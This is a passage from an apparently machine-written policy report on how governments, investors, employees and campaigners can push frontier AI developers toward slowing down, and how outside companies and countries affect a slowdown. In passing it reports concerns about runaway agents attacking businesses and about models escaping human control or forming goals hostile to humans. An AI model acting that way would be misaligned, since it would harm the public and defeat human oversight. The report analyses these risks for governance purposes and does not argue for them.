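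Anthropic has kept both restrictions, so the department has not got the terms it wanted. But other developers have now seen the consequences a refusal can have. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption, which shows that a government buyer's conditions can also affect its contractors. The same method could promote safe practice. If the department required its contractors to use only independently audited models, many developers would have a strong reason to get an audit.

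### Investors

Investors can ask questions, vote, or refuse to buy shares. Refusing has the most effect on a company that is short of money, and Anthropic was not. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It still sold shares to the public, raising $81.3 billion, and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. It may need investors more in future, because it has committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

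Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before the sale, and filed it on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the filing of the rocket and AI company SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that its models may improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, and that its safety measures could slow it down relative to less careful rivals. It makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that they will be right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

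These statements carry more legal weight than a blog post. People who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over an important false statement in the filing, without proving that it meant to deceive them. The State of AI, a website, argues that frank warnings used to help Anthropic's brand with no downside, but will now have one. A warning also protects the company, though, because investors cannot easily complain about a risk it described. A successful lawsuit would repay shareholders for their losses but give nothing to a victim like Hugging Face.

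As thezvi reads the filing, Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. The company presents recursive self-improvement as central to its business and expects to lose to its rivals without it. thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it looks like a normal business.

#### Who controls Anthropic after the listing?

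The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five kinds of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share on ordinary matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one shared company | 50.1 percent of votes on ordinary matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
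| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few special matters |

Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, whether they want faster releases or more testing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Trust is supposed to keep the company to that balance, but thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

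Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a long delay could be very expensive.

The listing has probably made Anthropic more open, but it has probably also made restraint harder. The company announced in an amended filing that it had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Less than two weeks after trading began, Amodei announced the six-week training delay, so becoming a public company has not yet stopped Anthropic from slowing down. The founders' control may have helped, because no group of shareholders could have overruled them. Slowing down would be harder after several quarters of disappointing revenue.

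Since investors have few votes, they would do best to ask for specific facts before buying, such as how many serious incidents a company has had, what share of its computing power goes to safety, who can stop a release and how often anyone has done so. Large funds have the most reason to ask, because a fund that owns shares across the economy also partly owns many of the businesses that a runaway agent might attack.

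### Employees

Frontier developers depend on a small number of people who are hard to replace. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee. If one employee refuses a task, a colleague may be assigned it instead, so refusal works best when many employees join in and the employer is able to meet their demands.

In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

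In the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies ask the United States government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control how fast automated AI research advances. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement's website (Pacing the Frontier, 2026) listed 1,171 signatories at one point, and the number had reached 1,224 by the next day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

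Many signatories were senior, including Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. OpenAI's support was cautious. According to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, the company said AI progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it.

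Some of the statement's critics had signed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the new tools will not become excessive. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wants to go further and coordinate a slowdown. Outside opponents often attacked the statement as a call for an immediate pause, but thezvi points out that it does not call for one.

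Amodei had signed the statement, so Anthropic employees risked little by signing it, but it also put little pressure on the company. It was more useful for showing companies that senior people at their rivals shared their worries, which can matter a great deal in an assurance game. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines signed partly for that reason, and wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Amodei's plan followed within seven weeks, though the attack on Hugging Face had also influenced him. The statement's request has had less success, since none of the Accord's four layers of control limits the pace of development.

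Some employees left. According to The State of AI, one of them, Coxon, had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead. David Robinson called for binding laws after leaving OpenAI's safety team. People who resign can speak more freely and may warn the public about something it could not otherwise see. But the company loses an employee who might have objected to the next bad decision, and can replace them with someone less concerned.

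Employees may also have less influence in future. If AI can do most of the research, a company will lose less when its researchers refuse to work. Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development in August.

### Campaigners

Campaigners can make customers, recruits and politicians think worse of a company. This matters most to a company that markets itself on its good reputation, as Anthropic does. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". In the statement, the Center accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The news site The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl,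 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The statement did not visibly deter investors, and Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and these groups would probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. A campaign with one specific demand, such as restoring a particular safeguard, would give the company a clearer way to respond.

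A common objection to such campaigns is that they are hardest on the companies that disclose most. METR could show that Anthropic had understated its acceleration only because Anthropic had given it private data. Anthropic also had the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, though only a C+. California built much of its case against OpenAI on the company's own disclosures. A company that publishes nothing gives its critics little to quote, so other companies may decide to disclose less.

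The objection applies more strongly to punishing a company for reporting an incident than to the Center's statement. Anthropic's business strategy and its broken promise were already public, and a company that advertises its safety can expect people to check its claims. Campaigners could still treat companies more evenly by asking all frontier developers the same questions and counting a refusal to answer as a bad answer.

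## What if some companies or countries stay outside?

If careful developers slow down, careless ones can catch up. The most powerful models might then belong to the companies that take the least care, and the danger could be greater than if nobody had slowed down. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that a slowdown which simply lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

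### When a partial slowdown backfires

Suppose the danger depends on who first builds a very powerful model. A careful leader has a 90 percent chance of being first, and its model would have a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careless outsider has a 10 percent chance of being first, and its model would have a 20 percent chance of causing one. The total risk of catastrophe is 5.6 percent.

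Now the leader slows down and uses the time to halve its own risk to 2 percent. If the outsider's chance of being first stays at 10 percent, the total risk falls to 3.8 percent. If that chance rises to 20 percent, the total is 5.6 percent again and the leader has gained nothing by waiting. If it rises to 40 percent, the total is 9.2 percent. How far it rises depends on three things:

- How close the outsider is. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, uses up about a ninth of a one-year lead but the whole of a six-week lead.
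- How much the outsider depends on the leader. A follower can copy published research, train its model on the answers of the leader's model (a method called distillation), or buy chips that the leader's government controls. A follower that learns from the leader gains on it more slowly as the gap closes, as in Gan's model of two countries.
- Whether the outsider would slow down too. In the models of competing firms described earlier, one firm's restraint can slow its rivals at least partly.

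The example makes racing look better than it is, because it assumes that the outsider's model does no harm if it comes second. A leader that wins the race still has to stop the careless outsider from building the same kind of model a few months later, or defend against it.

### Meta

In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He expects customers to avoid agents that do not follow instructions, and points out that companies are liable for harm their systems cause. Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait. Zuckerberg wants more independent evaluators. He also says Meta has committed most of its computing power to products that serve people, instead of "racing towards recursive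 self-improvement".

David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, made a similar argument more bluntly. He told companies frightened by their own models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

The Muse delay is good evidence that a large developer can wait several months on its own. But Meta delayed a release, which may not have slowed its research. Customers and courts also do less to stop a developer from harming strangers than from harming its customers.

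Meta is only partly an outsider, because it signed the Accord and is subject to the EU AI Act. Its refusal is also less of a threat to a slowdown than it may seem if Meta keeps its promise about computing power, because its rivals most want to slow automated AI research. An auditor could check the promise against Meta's computing records.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. If the model turns out to be dangerous, copies will remain on computers all over the world, and users can remove the safeguards. Open weights also have large benefits. Businesses and universities can run these models on their own servers without paying for a licence, and researchers can study them in detail.

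The best open models are close behind the leading companies' publicly available ones. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, came fourth among 189 models that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared. It scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of finding security flaws in software. In August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, an open-weight version of its strongest model.

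These rankings probably understate the gap because they leave out models that developers keep internal, such as the three stronger ones that Anthropic showed METR. The best open models seem to be months, not years, behind the best public models, and further behind the leading developers' internal models.

A safeguard on a closed model therefore protects the public from misuse of a new ability only until an open model has the same ability, but that delay can still be valuable. Favaro and Clark report that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, faster than defenders could patch them. Each month before an open model can find the same flaws gives defenders more time to patch them.

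### China

President Trump rejected calls to slow down in September, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He claimed it led China by at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

If Trump is right about the lead, American developers could spend several more months on safety and still be ahead. His argument is stronger if the lead is small or likely to shrink. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks the lead rests mainly on better access to computing power, and that China is determined to close the gap. *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (The Conversation, 2026) argues that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI as well. That is plausible to the extent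 that Chinese developers learn from American models, but they also do original research, so they would probably slow down less than the Americans.

The Chinese government is tightening its AI rules, contrary to the race argument's further assumption that China would not restrain its own companies. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, announced faster work on AI legislation and on safety standards that cover a model from development to use. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. The agency also plans transition periods and room for experiments, and it still wants to encourage open models. According to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, the rules are likely to cover DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

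Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

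The essay may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing down. Chinese developers are also pursuing the kind of research that Amodei most wants to pace. jacquesthibs notes that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

Chinese state media seem to object more to being left out of writing the rules than to caution. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) argued that it was better to slow down a bit than to risk an irreversible disaster. In September, the newspaper compared the American developers' plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Amodei's plan includes talks with authoritarian governments, but only as its third step.

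Even a strict Chinese system might not reassure American developers, because they could not easily see whether it worked. CNA notes that China relies on legal duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed embedded evaluators.

### How to bring outsiders in

The government of a large market can set conditions for everyone who sells there. The EU can already restrict any general-purpose model on its market, wherever the developer is based. Such conditions have little effect on models that a company uses only internally, or on weights that anyone can download. But many businesses use open models through hosting platforms, and a government could require those platforms to offer only models that have passed certain tests.

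Export controls on chips are another source of pressure. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. By slowing Chinese developers, the controls make it safer for American ones to slow down too. But they do little to encourage safe practice in China, because they cut off careful and careless companies alike. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, but he has not made safe practice a condition. A government could instead offer chips or cloud computing to foreign developers that accept inspection. 青原 lists export controls among the things that destroy trust between governments, so the controls may gain time but make an agreement harder to reach.

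Developers can also give their safety methods away, so that outsiders can be careful at lower cost. In the earlier two-firm example, free tools that cut the cost of care from 10 to below 7.5 would make even a selfish firm careful. In this section's example, tools that halved the outsider's risk would lower the total risk from 5.6 to 4.6 percent without anyone slowing down. Slowing down would then help as long as the outsider's chance of being first stayed below about 32 percent, up from 20 percent without the tools.

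China says it wants this kind of sharing. 青原 calls for open-source tools that identify risks and trace vulnerabilities. 青原 also writes that in 2026 a single flaw in an open model hurt companies in dozens of countries, and that incompatible reporting rules delayed the response. But China is also considering export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, according to Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*. The proposal exempts technology that is already public. Developers will also want to withhold any safety method that makes models more capable.

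Only governments can make an agreement binding across borders. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026), and Trump promised "joint guardrails". They announced no way to check that either country keeps these commitments. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that companies and researchers in the two countries should also share safety information directly.

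Inspectors should probably start with chips, because a few companies design and make nearly all the advanced ones. Goldstein thinks a pause would be unenforceable without monitoring the chip supply chain, including physical checks. Counting chips would show how much computing power a country had, but inspectors would need access to data centres to learn how it was using the chips.

### Pledges that depend on others

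A company can promise to be careful if its rivals are. Suppose that in the two-firm example Firm B makes a binding promise to be careful if, and only if, Firm A is. Firm A can then no longer gain by being careless alone. It loses 10 if both firms are careful and 15 if both are careless, so it chooses to be careful. This works only if Firm B can see what Firm A does.

With more than two parties, the pledge has to specify how many must join before it takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests required 44 named countries to ratify it, and it is still not in force because several have refused. The Paris climate agreement required only 55 countries that together produced 55 percent of emissions, and it took effect in less than a year. A pledge on AI could take effect once developers with most of the frontier's computing power had signed, so that no single company could block it. Companies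 that had not joined would still pose a risk to the signatories, but a smaller one than if each signatory had slowed down alone.

In their June essay, Favaro and Clark set out what a credible joint slowdown would need:

- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have actually stopped.
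- The terms specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They also explain why coordinating a pause is harder than arms control. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many other uses, and a company that secretly continues could take the lead. The superpowers did learn to verify limits on nuclear missiles, but that took decades.

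Critics suspected that Anthropic had chosen conditions nobody could meet. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the essay was "a genuine call to slow down" and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The essay appeared days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock-market listing, and the company did not answer the magazine's questions about how a brake would work. Goldstein takes the warning more seriously but points out that it never mentions China, and a global pause would need China's cooperation.

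A company with conditions like these can continue at full speed and still truthfully say that it is willing to stop. Anthropic has done more than that since June. It gave METR's staff employee-level access and delayed a training run without waiting for anyone. But the June essay does not specify which developers would have to join or what evidence would satisfy Anthropic. If it did, a rival could meet the conditions and hold Anthropic to its word.

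### What a company can do whatever others do

The presence of companies or countries that stay outside is an argument against giving up a lead, but most safe practices reduce a developer's lead only slightly. For example, rivals' progress, in China or anywhere else, gave OpenAI no good reason to leave its July tests unmonitored.

| Practice | Cost in speed | Value if rivals do not follow |
|---|---|---|
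| Protecting model weights | Some inconvenience for researchers | Higher, because it stops outsiders from catching up by theft |
| Monitoring agents and isolating tests | Some computing power and interrupted work | Still prevents the developer's own accidents |
| Reporting incidents and vulnerabilities | Very little | Still helps victims and defenders |
| Sharing safety methods | Little, unless they also improve capabilities | Higher, because careless developers may use them |
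| Delaying a model for weeks to fix a known fault | Part of the lead | Positive if the lead is much longer than the delay |
| Pausing for a long time or capping the pace | Possibly the whole lead | Possibly negative |

Only the delay in the last row clearly requires other companies to join. For shorter delays, a developer has to compare the time it needs with its lead over rivals. Leading developers already make that comparison privately, since they know their own unreleased models and can test their rivals' public ones. If they shared it with an outside evaluator, the evaluator could judge whether a developer that says its rivals force it to rush really has no time to spare.
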